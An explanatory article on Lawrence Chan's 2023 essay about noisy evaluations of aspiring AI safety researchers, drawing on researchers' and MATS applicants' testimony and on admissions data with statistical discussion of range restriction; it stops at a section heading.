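# Lawrence Chan on noisy evaluations of aspiring AI safety researchers

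## What Chan argued in 2023

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Newcomers to the field are usually evaluated early on, through a fellowship application, a coding test, an interview or a trial period at an organisation. Lawrence Chan published the essay *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* on the discussion forum LessWrong on 5 February 2023. Chan argued that a rejection, a poor first impression or even a poor spell in a job is weaker evidence about a newcomer's ability than the newcomer tends to think, and that many people give up too early as a result.

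Chan was then a researcher at ARC Evals, the team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that tested language models for dangerous abilities and later became a separate organisation, METR. Chan had previously worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and studied for a PhD at UC Berkeley under Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, according to the MATS profile page *Lawrence Chan*. The PhD was at the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and Chan had taken leave from it in January 2022 to join Redwood.

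Conversations with two groups of people prompted the essay. A few people had given up on AI safety after a rejection from SERI MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, or from REMIX, a short programme at Redwood Research. Redwood says REMIX participants studied the inner workings of neural networks. Chan had also met "far too many" people who were afraid to apply for any technical position after one bad exchange with a top researcher at a conference. Chan gives no counts and says at the top that the essay took about four hours and was an experiment in writing fast, so it should be weighed as an experienced person's opinion.

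An evaluation here is any judgement of a person's fitness for research, including the person's own. Noise is variation in those judgements that does not reflect differences in ability, as when two reviewers disagree about the same form. Bias is consistent error in one direction, such as a preference for confident speakers. A proxy is something easy to observe, such as grades, that stands in for research ability. To update is to change how likely one thinks something is after seeing evidence, and to over-update is to change it more than the evidence warrants. Chan uses "noisy" more loosely than this, which causes some problems later.

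### Four kinds of evaluation

Applications are the most common source of bad news, and Chan's main complaint about them is that reviewers see so little of each applicant. Some reviewers have only a short form and a CV. Others get one interview of thirty minutes or an hour, and even a work trial or a day on site yields only a few hours of material. Reviewers also read quickly. UC Berkeley, for example, expects first-round reviewers for its AI PhD programme to spend around ten minutes on each application. Chan rates education, grades and publication counts as relatively weak indicators of research success, while motivation, project management and research taste (a sense of which problems are worth working on), which may matter more, hardly show in an application. Taste is especially hard to judge in beginners, because almost everyone starts out with poor ideas.

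Luck also affects evaluations. An applicant may have just solved a very similar coding problem, or may have built the application around a project that the particular reviewer dislikes. Chan interviews badly at seven or eight in the morning, while others do worse later in the day. Some rejections have little to do with the applicant. The organisation may have no money or headcount, want a different skill, or have a few exceptional candidates in that batch. Chan had heard of a very qualified candidate who missed out on a job because of a clerical error and later got it.

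A first meeting at a party or a conference offers still less to go on, since it may last only a few minutes and appearance, stereotypes and reputation all affect the judgement. Charm is a poor proxy for research ability, because many top AI researchers are introverted or socially awkward. Explaining a research idea to a stranger also takes effort, so a sound idea may fail because it was explained badly. Chan adds that people often resort to base rates when pressed, so a senior researcher who tells a newcomer that they probably won't be a great researcher may only mean that most people won't. The remark is then less personal, although the base rate still applies to the newcomer.

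Chan concedes that poor performance in a research job or a long work trial is a stronger signal than a rejection or a bad first meeting, but gives other reasons for discounting it. Jobs that look alike need different skills. Chan's example is research engineers at the AI company Anthropic, at Redwood and in an academic lab. Personal troubles, quarrels with colleagues or a manager's style can hurt anyone's work, and changing jobs often removes these problems. Employers also let people go because money is short or the research is changing direction. Finally, people improve, and Chan knew many who went from little background in mathematics or computer science to novel research within a few years, mainly through self-study.

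Chan thinks the most damage happens in self-assessment. Although people know more about themselves than an interviewer does, Chan argues that new researchers predict their own later performance badly, often worse than a simple rule based on how similar people have done. They discount the skills they have because those skills feel easy. They see all their own failures but few of other people's, since people advertise their successes and keep quiet about their failures. Most people feel stupid when they can't solve a problem, but each of them feels only their own stupidity. Newcomers also may not know what a team wants, or how willing it is to try someone inexperienced. Depression lowers people's estimates of themselves, mania raises them, and hunger can lower them too.

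Mood can raise or lower the estimate, but the other factors in that last list mostly lower it. This makes most of the list an argument for bias rather than noise in the strict sense, and the essay's advice depends on that argument more than on anything Chan says about interviews.

### Why people over-update

Chan offers a psychological explanation for the over-updating and labels it speculative. One part is what Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, calls "anxious underconfidence", a fear of trying and failing that is out of proportion to the consequences, so that a person avoids even tests of their ability that take little effort. The other part is self-handicapping, which means preparing an excuse in advance by keeping expectations too low to be disappointed. AI safety research is hard, and people who think it important have more reason to dread finding out that they can't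 contribute. Chan guesses that most people do none of this consciously.

Chan says that talking someone out of one negative evaluation does little good, because they will over-update on a different one. The essay's long lists of reasons for distrusting evaluations may therefore not help the readers who most need them, since their problem did not come from reasoning.

Laboratory work partly supports the account. *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence* reports that earlier experiments found a robust link between symptoms of anxiety and depression and low confidence in people whose performance was unimpaired. In *Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs*, participants who began with lower expectations of themselves also updated more negatively on new feedback, though the correlations were modest (0.26 and 0.33).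 A similar pattern appeared when participants judged someone else, so part of it may be ordinary confirmation bias, unrelated to anxiety.

There is also evidence that thinking "it wasn't about me" has the effect Chan hopes for. In *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs* (2026), Mayer, Schröder and colleagues had 64 students estimate things such as the heights of houses and the weights of animals, and gave them scores that supposedly compared them with other students. For some categories, the researchers warned that the computer might have altered the score. Students who attributed a score to the computer changed their beliefs about their ability less. But someone who deserved a rejection can also comfort themselves by thinking it wasn't about them, and the experiment cannot show whether people discount the right feedback, because the researchers had programmed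 all the scores beforehand.

### The advice and its limits

Chan advises readers to stop trying to draw conclusions from a few bits of evidence and to gather more by trying to learn the skills they think they lack, applying to programmes they are sure will refuse them, and attempting the research they think they can't do. The essay's phrase for this is "touch reality", which Chan had explained about a month earlier in a companion essay, *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*. There it means running an experiment or proving a theorem that could show one's idea to be wrong, before spending months on a plan. The 2023 essay applies the same rule to beliefs about oneself. Chan also recommends that readers, on average, be more ambitious and more willing to take career risks.

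Chan ends with fairly generous caveats, invoking the "law of equal and opposite advice", the idea that for any piece of advice, some people need to hear the reverse. Scott Alexander's *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?* gives the example that some people need to be less hard on themselves, while others need to stop making excuses. Chan therefore tells readers who enjoy a job in which they do good that they should probably stay in it, and tells those already pushing hard to stop if more effort would hurt them. Chan adds that it is okay to rest, and offered to write a post with the opposite advice if readers took this one too far. In a note on the series to which both essays belong, *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research*, Chan describes much of the advice as aimed at "past Lawrence". Such advice suits people who resemble the younger Chan, and applicants have to judge whether they do.

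### Five things under one word

What Chan calls noise includes at least five different problems, and an applicant would need to respond to each in a different way.

| Problem | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | A lucky coding question, an interview at a bad hour | Apply again, and to several places |
| Bias | Evaluators prefer outgoing people; newcomers discount their own strengths | Seek a different kind of test, such as a finished piece of work |
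| Missing information | Ten minutes with a CV that cannot show research taste | Produce something that shows it, and send it |
| Mismatch with one role | A team needs skills that another team would not | Try a different role |
| Lack of places | No headcount, or an unusually strong batch | Wait, or look where there is more room |

All five make rejection weaker evidence of inability. Only random variation is noise in the statistical sense, and only it reliably averages out over repeated attempts. If the interviewers at ten organisations all favour confident speakers, a candidate who applies to all ten will face the same error each time. Missing information is harder to notice, because two reviewers who read the same thin file can agree completely and both be wrong. Agreement between reviewers therefore does not prove that they have measured ability.

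A programme may reject someone for lack of places without misjudging them. With thirty places and a perfect ranking, it would still turn away the thirty-first best applicant, who might be very good. Rejecting someone because they don't match a job can also be the right decision about that job. Chan's point that people improve is a separate issue, because an evaluation can be accurate at the time and out of date two years later.

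Rejected applicants seldom learn which of these reasons applied. Chan warns readers not to assume immediately that they were rejected for being bad, which seems right. But they have no better grounds for immediately blaming bad luck, and applicants who do so may keep sending the same uninformative application.

### From "noisy" to "be more ambitious"

If evaluations are weak evidence, a newcomer should change their mind less after a rejection. The same applies to positive evaluations, and Chan remarks in a footnote that people take positive evaluations of their peers far too seriously. The advice to "be more ambitious" therefore also depends on the premise that newcomers as a group currently aim too low.

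Chan bases that premise on personal impressions of having spent much more time encouraging people to be ambitious than the reverse, and of being repeatedly surprised by how often people don't apply for jobs they are clearly qualified for. Chan was well placed to notice this, but people who seek out a researcher for encouragement are not a random sample of newcomers, and the overconfident have less reason to ask. The companion essay also gives a different picture of the same group. Looking back in late 2024, Chan recalled that the typical newcomer in mid-to-late 2022 had read a few machine learning papers and was trying to combine several recent ideas into an ambitious project, which was unlikely to work. The two essays are compatible, since people can underrate themselves while overrating their plans, but together they make it hard to conclude that newcomers simply aim too low.

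In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) asked 500 people to judge which of two equally likely possibilities was true after seeing a single clue, whose reliability varied across sixteen levels. When the clue was right less than 60% of the time, people changed their beliefs too much, and they treated the very weakest clues as if they were twice as strong as they were. When it was right at least two-thirds of the time, people changed their beliefs too little. The estimated crossover was at 64%. So if a rejection is as uninformative as Chan believes, we should expect even people who are not anxious to over-update on it. However, they would also overreact to weak good news, and nobody in this experiment was learning about their own talents.

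Findings conflict on whether people give more weight to bad news about themselves. In three experiments, Müller-Pinzler, Czekalla and colleagues (2019, *Negativity-bias in forming beliefs about own abilities*) found that participants learning about their own ability at an unfamiliar estimation task revised their beliefs more after worse-than-expected scores than after better-than-expected ones. The effect appeared only when they were learning about themselves and was stronger in those with low self-esteem. The researchers also note that earlier studies had repeatedly found the opposite for things that people see as hard to change, such as IQ. They suggest that people attend to bad news when they see a chance to improve. That explanation only partly fits Chan's newcomers, because someone who quits after one rejection has presumably decided that their ability is fixed.

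Other research gives reason to doubt Chan's premise. Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018), in *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait*, summarise many studies in which people generally respond less to noisy feedback on their performance than probability theory prescribes. In *Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self‐Concept*, participants revised their views of themselves more after positive feedback than after negative. Chan is most plausibly describing a real but atypical group, people with low self-esteem or high anxiety who are learning something new. Their share of AI safety applicants is unknown.

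In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, Yudkowsky predicts that his own advice on underconfidence will be uneven in this way, helping the underconfident much more than the overconfident. Much like Chan, he recommends testing one's skills wherever the result will come quickly. But he also tells readers to update hard on a single piece of evidence if they don't already have twenty others. A newcomer with one rejection and no track record is in that position, and Chan would have them update only a little. Which of the two is right depends on how well selection in AI safety separates people who would do good research from people who would not. The only relevant figures in Chan's essay are one anonymous researcher's scores, partly reconstructed from memory, for sixty junior people met over the years.

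## Testimony from researchers, applicants and readers

### Researchers whose early evaluations went badly

Chan's early record was discouraging. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Chan recalls deliberately avoiding science and mathematics at high school and starting university unable to code. At a 2015 workshop of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, the organiser told Chan that their maths was probably not good enough to contribute to AI safety. The AI company OpenAI rejected Chan for internships in 2017 and 2018, both times without an interview. Reviewers for ICLR, a large machine learning conference, harshly criticised the first draft of Chan's first paper. By early 2023 Chan had received offers from other AI labs and was fairly proud of at least five papers they had worked on in the previous year.

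Beth Barnes, whom Chan credits with inspiring the essay, contributed a longer list to its appendix. Barnes found undergraduate computer science very hard and was depressed for part of it. During a research internship, Barnes spent most of the summer on an apparent flaw in an algorithm that turned out to be a bug Barnes had introduced at the start. Barnes decided afterwards that technical research was a bad fit. No big technology company offered Barnes an internship interview. An AI lab declined to extend a fixed-term role and instead offered Barnes a very junior job as an operations assistant. People at a lab discussed firing Barnes, and twice a manager who could have kept working with Barnes chose not to.

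When the essay came out, Barnes was running ARC Evals, which later became METR. *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024) introduces Barnes as METR's co-founder and head of research. Barnes had probably scored below the usual bar on the entrance test for MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp, but was admitted, and the bootcamp helped restore Barnes's confidence in coding. Working in pairs there, Barnes noticed that people with a reputation for being good at coding weren't that much faster. Chan recommends this sort of direct test, and Barnes would probably have missed it if the bootcamp had applied its usual bar strictly.

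Scott Emmons, a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI when the essay appeared, reported that the centre had rejected him for its internship. The trading firm Jane Street also turned him down for an internship in the final round. Emmons explains both rejections by saying that he doesn't shine in interviews that require solving problems on the spot.

Little of this is noise in the strict sense of random variation. Chan agrees that the ICLR draft was mediocre, and the workshop organiser may have been right about Chan's maths in 2015. Barnes did lose a summer to a bug. These evaluations may have gone out of date. Emmons describes a type of test that suits some people badly, which is a form of bias. The essay's clearest example of noise is a Redwood Research manuscript that received initial scores of 3, 5 and 9 from three reviewers.

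These histories show that people can be rejected early and still have a research career. Chan draws roughly that conclusion, saying that a few negative evaluations don't mean someone can never become an AI safety researcher. But the histories don't show a newcomer how likely success is after a rejection, because everyone who testified had already succeeded. Those who failed or left the field had no reason to write to Chan. Suppose that programmes reject 1,000 people. A newcomer could hear three encouraging stories whether 20 or 400 of those people went on to do good research, and couldn't tell from the stories which number was right.

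Chan adds that several other AI safety researchers had similar experiences. This is evidence about how many successful researchers were once rejected, but a newcomer needs to know how many rejected people go on to succeed. Many successful researchers could have been rejected simply because selective programmes reject almost everyone at some point, including most of the people who later fail.

Outcomes can also mislead in the other direction, making evaluators look better at predicting than they were. One reader of the essay quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming's recollection of a colleague named Clogston. Hamming would have fired him, but a more patient manager kept him on. Clogston's first success gave him confidence, and he went on to have a steady stream of good ideas. If confidence works this way, some rejected people fail partly because they were rejected, and even in a complete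 record of outcomes, their failures would look like correct predictions.

### Evaluators on their own judgement

Barnes later made hiring decisions as a manager, based on anything from a quick look at a CV to an extended work trial, and felt very uncertain about most of them. Even long trials left a lot of doubt. Candidates start with different skills and knowledge, but Barnes usually wanted to know how fast they would grow, which is harder to assess. Measuring growth takes at least two observations, far enough apart for the candidate to learn something in between, and few trials can last that long.

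Performance in the trials also seemed to depend heavily on circumstances, such as whether a candidate worked from the office and how much energy Barnes put into managing them. Ideally, Barnes would have tried everyone in the conditions that suited them best, but there wasn't the time or money. Barnes was confused that several people who weren't kept on had better technical skills than Barnes remembered having at their age. Barnes also knew directly of a clerical rejection like the one Chan mentions, possibly the same case.

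This testimony is more useful than the case histories in one respect, because Barnes had little to gain from admitting to being uncertain. But Barnes doesn't say how often the decisions turned out wrong, and an uncertain manager may still choose much better than chance.

A senior researcher who asked to remain anonymous made the essay's only attempt to count errors. The researcher listed people they had met before 2021 who were junior or new to the field then, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking up online what the person had done since. The reported figures cover 60 junior people who already cared about AI safety at the first meeting. Both ratings used a ten-point scale, and most scores fell between 5 and 8.

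Current promise scores were on average 0.05 points higher than those from the first meeting, so the researcher had neither overrated nor underrated the group as a whole. The individual differences had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.37 points, which is large when most scores fall within a three-point band. The people who had looked best mostly stayed promising or slipped slightly, while those who had looked weakest varied much more and tended to rise. The researcher attributes these changes to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme first scores to be followed by more ordinary ones when the scores contain error.

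The two people the researcher now rated highest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher concluded from this that a single meeting left them pretty bad at spotting great people at the junior stage.

How bad depends on a number that the researcher did not report, the spread of the ratings themselves. Call it s, and assume that it was the same for both sets of ratings. The variance of the difference between two such sets is 2s²(1 − r), where r is their correlation, a measure that runs from −1 to 1 with 0 meaning no relation. Setting this equal to 1.37² and rearranging gives:

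r = 1 − 1.37² / (2s²)

The table gives the results for three assumed values of s. The middle column shows the share of scores that would lie between 5 and 8 if the scores followed a bell curve centred on 6.5. All three shares fit the researcher's word "most".

| Assumed spread, s | Share of scores between 5 and 8 | Implied correlation, r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87% | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | 79% | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 68% | 0.58 |

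This is an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on the assumption. First impressions were almost worthless under the assumption at the top of the table and quite good under the one at the bottom, where someone who first seemed a point above average would typically still be more than half a point above it years later. We also can't tell from the story of the two best people how good first impressions were. On the same bell-curve assumption, the chance that at least one of the eventual top two out of 60 had first looked below average is roughly 40% when r is 0.35 and about 15% when r is 0.58.

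Other problems push the estimate in different directions. Some of the 60 will have become more or less promising since the meeting, which widens the gap between the ratings even if the first one was accurate. Random lapses of memory widen it too. Hindsight probably narrows it, since someone who knows how a person turned out may remember having seen it coming. The researcher was reconstructing the first ratings years later and said they didn't take the figures too seriously for that reason. The average difference of 0.05 is also weak evidence against bias, because the current ratings are one person's opinion too. If the researcher has always underrated quiet people, for example, both scores will be too low and the difference won't reveal it.

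Even so, the exercise has one advantage over the other testimony because its list included people who had not done well. It reasonably supports the claim that a single meeting leaves plenty of room for error, but not the stronger claim that a senior researcher's first impression carries no information.

### Two applicants to MATS

Two applicants have described being repeatedly rejected by MATS (formerly SERI MATS), and they give different explanations. MATS divides its places into streams, each with one mentor or team that chooses from that stream's applicants.

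*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes applying to nine streams for autumn 2026 and being rejected by eight. The Astra fellowship and OpenAI's own safety fellowship had already rejected the applicant, who then got into the OpenAI safety team's MATS stream after a single 25-minute interview. The applicant had also scored 435 out of 600 on a coding assessment, apparently near the bottom of the scores that others had posted online. The account advises future applicants to accept that luck plays a part and to apply even if they don't feel qualified.

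Some of the eight rejections may have been fair judgements of hurried applications rather than bad luck. The applicant says they had about a week to answer 14 questions for the nine streams, wrote some 4,500 words, and later regretted spreading the effort so thinly. In one essay they proposed work on a topic that many others were discussing at the time, which they came to think was a mistake. They wrote about 1,000 words for a stream whose work they weren't very excited about. The applicant was also stronger than readers of the advice might assume. They had no machine learning experience on their CV, but they had three research papers in mathematics and automated planning, an internship at a well-known technology company and a place on a master's course in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon.

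The other account, *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, concerns the summer 2024 round. MATS had rejected the author in earlier rounds. This time twelve of the 40 mentors invited the author to interview and five made offers, which the author later learned was unusual, but the author eventually took a different opportunity. After the earlier rejections, the author had wondered whether applying to more mentors would have helped, but concluded in 2024 that the bigger obstacle had probably been a lack of exciting AI safety research experience. Mentors were most interested in two projects on the CV, one on removing dangerous knowledge from AI models and one on testing models' autonomy at METR.

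If that is right, the earlier rejections reflected the author's experience at the time, and the author did better once that had changed. An applicant who attributed the rejections to noise and sent the same CV to more mentors might have kept failing. Five offers from twelve interviews also suggest that mentors can agree substantially about a candidate with a relevant record, although other mentors turned the author down after interviews that seemed to go reasonably well. Places were scarce, and the author gives the example of a mentor who interviews nine people out of 200 and accepts one.

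The two applicants disagree about how much their written answers helped them get in. The 2026 applicant thought essays were extremely important, especially for people with little background in AI safety, and had the impression that one essay had led to the OpenAI interview. The 2024 applicant found written answers less decisive than expected, having accepted an offer from a mentor whose questions they had not had time to answer. Both could be right, since the process changed between the two rounds and essays may matter more when a CV is thin. But successful applicants, like rejected ones, are guessing at why other people made these decisions.

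### Readers' responses

Readers who commented on *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* mostly agreed with it, as one would expect of people who chose to respond to an encouraging post. The more useful comments added causes of noise Chan had not discussed.

One commenter wrote that junior people "wildly overestimate" how often senior people form confident, lasting negative views of them. The commenter reported almost never forming such a view from one interaction, thought people could change a lot within a year or two, and expected only slightly less of someone who had done badly in a different kind of job. This should reassure people who fear that one awkward conversation has ruined their reputation, but it is one evaluator's account of their own habits, and people may not notice when an old impression still influences them.

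Another reader pointed out that many AI safety researchers consider some of their colleagues' work nearly useless or even harmful, so an evaluator can easily confuse a judgement of a research agenda with a judgement of the person proposing it. The commenter thought this fairly justified for senior researchers, whose choice of problems is part of their skill, but recommended judging juniors on abilities useful in many kinds of safety research. If this reader is right, a newcomer could do badly with every evaluator from one school of thought and well with those from another, and more applications would help only if they went to people with different views.

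A reader who mentored newcomers living far from the field's centres in the San Francisco Bay Area and London said that these newcomers get little feedback. Their contact with the field may consist of a few calls and written messages, so a rejection can be a large part of all the feedback they ever get. The reader admitted that a strong reaction to a rejection had at times felt like correct reasoning, even though they knew how noisy the source was, because there was so little other feedback to weigh against it. This problem differs from the anxiety that Chan emphasises, and newcomers in this position would benefit more from additional feedback than from reassurance.

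Some readers also replied with their own experiences. One had been mediocre in three AI safety internships before finding a better fit in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks. Despite good results, this reader still struggled to believe in their own ability. In the previous month, another had found even the idea of applying for something severely stressful, and felt better after reading the essay and the conversations around it.

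An evaluator who managed an office space for Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, also responded, saying that many of Chan's points applied to the rejections they sent. They posted the standard paragraph from those emails, in which they call the application process "fairly lightweight" and tell applicants that a no is therefore not a strong judgement of their work. They also invite applicants to apply again if they take on new projects that suit the office. The reason they give is consistent with their public comment to other readers that most applications contain little information, so it seems to be more than the usual kindness of a rejection email.

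LessWrong members reassessed the essay in the site's annual review, which covers posts that are at least a year old. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, members nominated 662 of the 6,264 posts written in 2023, and 408 people voted. Chan's essay came 122nd, well outside the 50 posts that the site features as the year's best. That is a respectable result, but the vote measures how much readers valued a post, not whether its claims are true.

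A reviewer wrote in late 2024 that the essay had become more relevant since its publication. According to the reviewer, more people wanted to enter the field as AI advanced, while more mentors had moved from assessing newcomers to doing research themselves, so programmes relied more on systems and rules of thumb. The reviewer gave no figures and may have been Chan himself, since authors can review their own posts and he reviewed the companion essay that year. The autumn 2026 round of MATS fits the description, since applicants for empirical research took two standardised tests of about an hour and a half each. It is less clear whether relying on such tests makes evaluations noisier, since a standard test removes some of the variation between assessors.

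## Admissions records and reviewing experiments

Standard tests can improve selection only if their scores help predict later work. *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis of five rounds of MATS applications dated 10 May 2026, provides the most detailed evidence from AI safety. It has no named author and isn't on MATS's website, and MATS doesn't appear to have published a version. It uses application records and mentors' ratings that an outsider wouldn't normally have, so it probably comes from someone working for or with MATS. The technical notes mention an instruction file for the AI model Claude, which suggests that an AI tool did part of the work. Some of the written summaries disagree with the tables beside them, and the tables are more trustworthy in those cases.

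### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, the first round with a fully central review. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining applications against written criteria. On the empirical track, which covers experimental research and attracted most of the applicants, the combined score was 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. Research experience counted for less if it was far from the work of the streams the applicant had picked.

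According to the summary, roughly the top 600 applicants advanced to the last stage, though a more detailed page lists 791 on the empirical track alone. In that last stage, applicants chose streams, and each stream ranked its own applicants. About 120 people got offers, which matches the number of fellows on MATS's *Summer 2026* page, and about 63 more went on a waiting list. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* counts an applicant as selected if at least one stream ranked them, because the number of offers also depends on the number of places.

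### What the scores predicted

MATS gave applicants in the three rounds before summer 2026 (7.0, 8.0 and 9.0) the same version of CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admission and with the ratings mentors gave fellows during the programme. Each rating averages four marks, for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission. The comparison with admission uses AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen selected applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unselected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

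| Round | CodeSignal and admission (AUC) | CodeSignal and mentors' ratings (correlation) | Variance in ratings explained by all application features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 (499 applicants) | -0.11 (57 fellows) | 8% (57 fellows) |
| 8.0 | 0.70 (894 applicants) | -0.18 (70 fellows) | 34% (67 fellows) |
| 9.0 | 0.78 (924 applicants) | 0.02 (71 fellows) | 26% (55 fellows) |

Applicants with higher coding scores were clearly more likely to get in, but once in, they didn't get better ratings. The average of the three correlations, weighted by the number of fellows, is about -0.09, with a 95% interval of roughly -0.23 to 0.05. The analyst recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. MATS still tells applicants for winter 2027 to expect a coding assessment of three to five hours if they get far enough on the empirical track.

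The last column comes from *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, in which the analyst tried to predict the ratings from everything on record about each applicant, including education, coding score and, in the two later rounds, reviewers' marks for qualities such as publication record and research independence. The summary of the whole analysis gives the explained share as "at most ~25%", but two of the three figures are higher. They are also better than they may sound, because 34% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.58 between predicted and actual ratings. With so few fellows, though, some of this is chance. With 55 fellows, seven to nine features (depending on how one counts them) would explain 13% to 17% of the variance on average even if none of them were related to the ratings. No single feature predicted ratings strongly in all three rounds.

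Mentors had not yet rated the summer 2026 fellows when the analysis appeared, so the analyst checked the composite score against other measures. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 empirical applicants and 0.68 among the 791 who reached the last stage. The first figure is partly circular, because a low composite score usually kept an applicant from reaching the streams.

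The other check used a five-hour research engineering task that Anthropic and OpenAI had designed for their joint stream. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that, among the 87 people who completed the task, the correlation between their scores and the composite was only 0.05 (95% interval from -0.17 to 0.26).

### Range restriction

These figures seem to support Chan, but they have a serious weakness. MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted, who resemble one another more than applicants in general do. Because of this problem, which statisticians call range restriction, a measure that separates strong applicants from weak ones may look useless among those admitted.

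Let r be the correlation between score and performance among all applicants, and let u be the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants. If admission depends only on the score and the relationship is linear, the correlation among those admitted is:

r' = ru / √(1 - r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.4, this gives 0.2 / √0.79, or about 0.225, less than half the true figure.

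Range restriction could well explain the take-home result. The 87 people had already passed several stages of selection, which narrowed the range of their composite scores, and 0.225 lies inside the interval for that result. So the composite might be a decent predictor among all applicants and still show almost no correlation in this group. The analyst agrees and expects the correlation among all applicants to be higher.

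The formula explains less of the CodeSignal result. An AUC between 0.70 and 0.78 means the scores of admitted and rejected applicants overlapped a lot. If scores roughly follow a bell curve and about a tenth of applicants get in, u is somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95. At u = 0.9, a true correlation of 0.5 would still appear as 0.46.

A related effect probably matters more. Reviewers looked at more than the coding score, so someone who got in with a weak score usually had another strength, such as good publications. This lowers the correlation among fellows, sometimes below zero.

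Suppose that coding scores correlate 0.3 with research performance among all applicants and 0.4 with reviewers' overall judgement. Suppose also that this judgement correlates 0.6 with performance, and that reviewers admit the top tenth. The correlation between coding score and performance among those admitted would then be about 0.13. These numbers are invented, but they show how any one ingredient of the selection looks less useful among the people admitted when the rest of the selection works better. The actual average of -0.09 is lower still, so CodeSignal probably isn't a strong predictor even among all applicants, though it may help to screen out people who can't code.

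Weak prediction among fellows therefore doesn't show that MATS rejected people arbitrarily. Streams ranked fewer than 1% of the empirical applicants in the lowest fifth by composite score, against 29% of those in the highest fifth. Most low scorers never reached a stream, but streams almost never ranked the ones who did. This is evidence that the evaluations agreed, but not that they were accurate, since nobody found out how the lowest scorers would have done as fellows. The analyst thinks selection can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed. The analysis is more encouraging for people in the highest fifth, most of whom also went unranked, because it calls fine ranking within that group "largely guesswork".

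### The Yale and LSE fellowships

Student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, had run similar checks on a smaller scale. Yale's group offered a selective introductory fellowship, and its organisers noticed that a few people who had barely got in became extremely engaged. In *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside compared interview scores with later engagement in four rounds from 2019 and 2020. Engagement ranged from dropping out of the fellowship to becoming the group's president. The organisers ranked at most 17 fellows at a time, and the correlations were -0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and -0.07.

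Commenters quickly raised range restriction. One pointed out that height hardly correlates with pay among professional basketball players, yet teams are still right to pick tall people. The organisers replied that in some terms they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. This partly answers the objection, but taking about 15 people from 22 would still reduce the standard deviation of scores to around 0.7 of its original value, and a true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as about 0.37.

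The bigger problem is sample size. The 95% interval for spring 2020, for example, ran from -0.67 to 0.66, so the interviews could have worked very well or been worse than useless. McCurdy and Woodside accepted this but argued that interviews were burdensome and that they had found no sign of a benefit after two years. This seems a reasonable basis for changing a student group's policy, but it isn't evidence that interviews don't work.

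The group at the London School of Economics (LSE) repeated the exercise with one term's fellows, after rejecting about 60% of applicants, and got a more mixed result. Total application scores explained about 35% of the variation in a combined measure of engagement and discussion quality, though with weak statistical support, and did not predict engagement alone. Interview scores predicted how well fellows did in discussions, but written scores did not. The LSE interview was a group discussion, so it tested almost exactly what the organisers later measured, which may be why it predicted better than Yale's. With so few fellows, the difference could also be chance.

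Neither group measured research ability. An applicant who would make an excellent researcher but dislikes student societies would count as a failure at Yale.

### Which fellows count as good

MATS's outcome measure is closer to what Chan cares about but is still a proxy. The four marks that mentors give mostly rise and fall together, and a single factor accounts for 60% to 70% of their variation. The analyst calls this a halo effect, meaning that a mentor's overall impression of a fellow influences every mark. A second set of internal reviews of fellows agreed only weakly with the mentors' ratings. Many fellows have only one mentor, so a low rating may reflect a strict mentor.

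Errors in the ratings limit how well anything can predict them. If two mentors' ratings of the same fellow would correlate at 0.5, a perfect measure of ability would correlate with one mentor's rating at only √0.5, or about 0.71. A measure that correlated with ability at 0.5 would correlate with that rating at about 0.35, even before any range restriction.

People also disagree about what mentors ought to value. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, wrote in the comments on his 2025 LessWrong post *AI safety undervalues founders* that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone replied that the quality of the median participant had obviously been falling, and that half the participants couldn't really explain by the end why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disagreed, citing rising mentor ratings, job placements and CodeSignal scores,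 and a falling acceptance rate. Habryka suspected that ratings were rising because more mentors just wanted machine learning skill. Kidd largely agreed with that description of the mentors but thought the change was good.

Another commenter, who had taken part in both the fourth and eighth rounds, guessed that quality had slipped slightly. They remembered more impressive people in the earlier round, but also more very weak ones. So part of the disagreement may be about whether to judge a round by its average fellow or its best few.

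The 2026 analysis doesn't settle the matter. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four rounds starting with summer 2024. This is hard to reconcile with a consistent rise, at least in those rounds, but it doesn't show a decline either. The mentors changed between rounds, and mentors who get used to strong fellows may rate more harshly. CodeSignal scores only weakly support Kidd's side because they correlated little with mentors' ratings. If Habryka is right about what the field needs, MATS could be choosing the wrong people even if a test predicted those ratings perfectly.

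### Two committees, one paper

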